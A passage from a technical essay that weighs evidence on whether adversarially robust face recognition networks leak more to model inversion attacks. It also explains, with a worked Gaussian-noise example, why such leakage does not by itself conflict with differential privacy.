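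| Regression | Pseudo-R² on the 32 other networks | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Published coefficients, standard attack and judge | 0.317 | 34 |
| Refitted, standard attack and judge | 0.598 | 28 |
| Refitted, stronger attacks | 0.655 | 21 |
| Refitted, robust judge | 0.701 | 16 |
| Refitted, stronger attacks and robust judge | 0.740 | 16 |

The improvement on networks outside the fitting set is evidence that the relationship extends beyond the original three defences. But about two thirds of the increase from 0.317 to 0.740 came from refitting the coefficients, before any change to the attack or the judge. On the 16 fitted networks, the same changes lowered the fit from 0.818 to 0.672. The 32 test networks also cover only eight training methods, each used on two datasets and two network designs, so they are not 32 independent tests.

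The coefficients are unstable too. Torp and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction once they knew a network's robustness. In Smith and colleagues' regression with stronger attacks and the original judge, ordinary accuracy had a large positive coefficient. Robustness to the smallest changes had a positive coefficient in the original regression and a negative one in all four new ones. Some instability is expected because the predictors overlap, but it means there is no settled formula for how much robustness a network loses for a given amount of privacy.

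The robust judge may also bias the results towards the hypothesis. It relies on the same kind of features as an adversarially trained target, so it could find reconstructions from that target especially easy to recognise. It recognised only 46% of the faces reconstructed from an undefended network, compared with 82% for the original judge on the same images. Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as ground truth. Asking people to identify the faces would be a useful check.

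The attacker can move only among faces that the generator can draw, which could plausibly make robust networks leak more. Their gradients tend to trace the eyes, mouth and outline of the face, which the generator can follow, whereas a non-robust network's gradients often point towards patterns that no realistic face contains. However, Smith and colleagues directly measured how well the gradients match the generator, and this measure predicted leakage on the other networks very poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085.

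Both regressions use only face recognition networks. Torp and colleagues also tried anti-adversarial training on photos of dogs, but nobody has shown that the numerical relationship holds for medical scans or text.

### Why a law of model inversion would not be a theorem about DP

Even if someone proved that every accurate, robust face classifier allows model inversion, it wouldn't follow that robustness conflicts with DP, because DP can permit a model to reveal what model inversion recovers.

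For example, a class might contain 10,000 photographs, each with 64 × 64 greyscale pixels between 0 and 1. Adding or removing one photograph changes the sum of the images by a Euclidean distance of at most 64. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 5.3 · 64 to each pixel of the sum is enough to publish it with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Dividing the noisy sum by 10,000 gives an average image with noise of about 0.034 per pixel, or 9 brightness levels out of 255. If the photographs show the same person in the same pose, this average is a recognisable portrait that satisfies DP for every photograph.

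Torp and colleagues note that their own attack produces a likeness of the class and doesn't try to copy any particular training image. In one test they deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training photograph before training. The attack still produced recognisable faces 59% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary network of similar accuracy. The network was trained without most of each face, so the generator must have filled in the missing parts from what it had learned from other faces.

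Resistance to model inversion doesn't imply DP either. In another experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the network could fit them only by memorising each photograph. It got 99.6% of the training labels right and 0.1% of the test labels. Model inversion failed, but the network was extremely far from DP, because an attacker could identify training photographs with more than 99% accuracy by checking whether the network gave each photograph its assigned label.

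Treating all the photographs of a person as a single record would let DP protect the person's likeness, but it would also stop the network from learning to recognise that person, even with no robustness requirement. Without those photographs, the network's chance of naming the person correctly would be close to zero, and adding them could raise that chance to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ.
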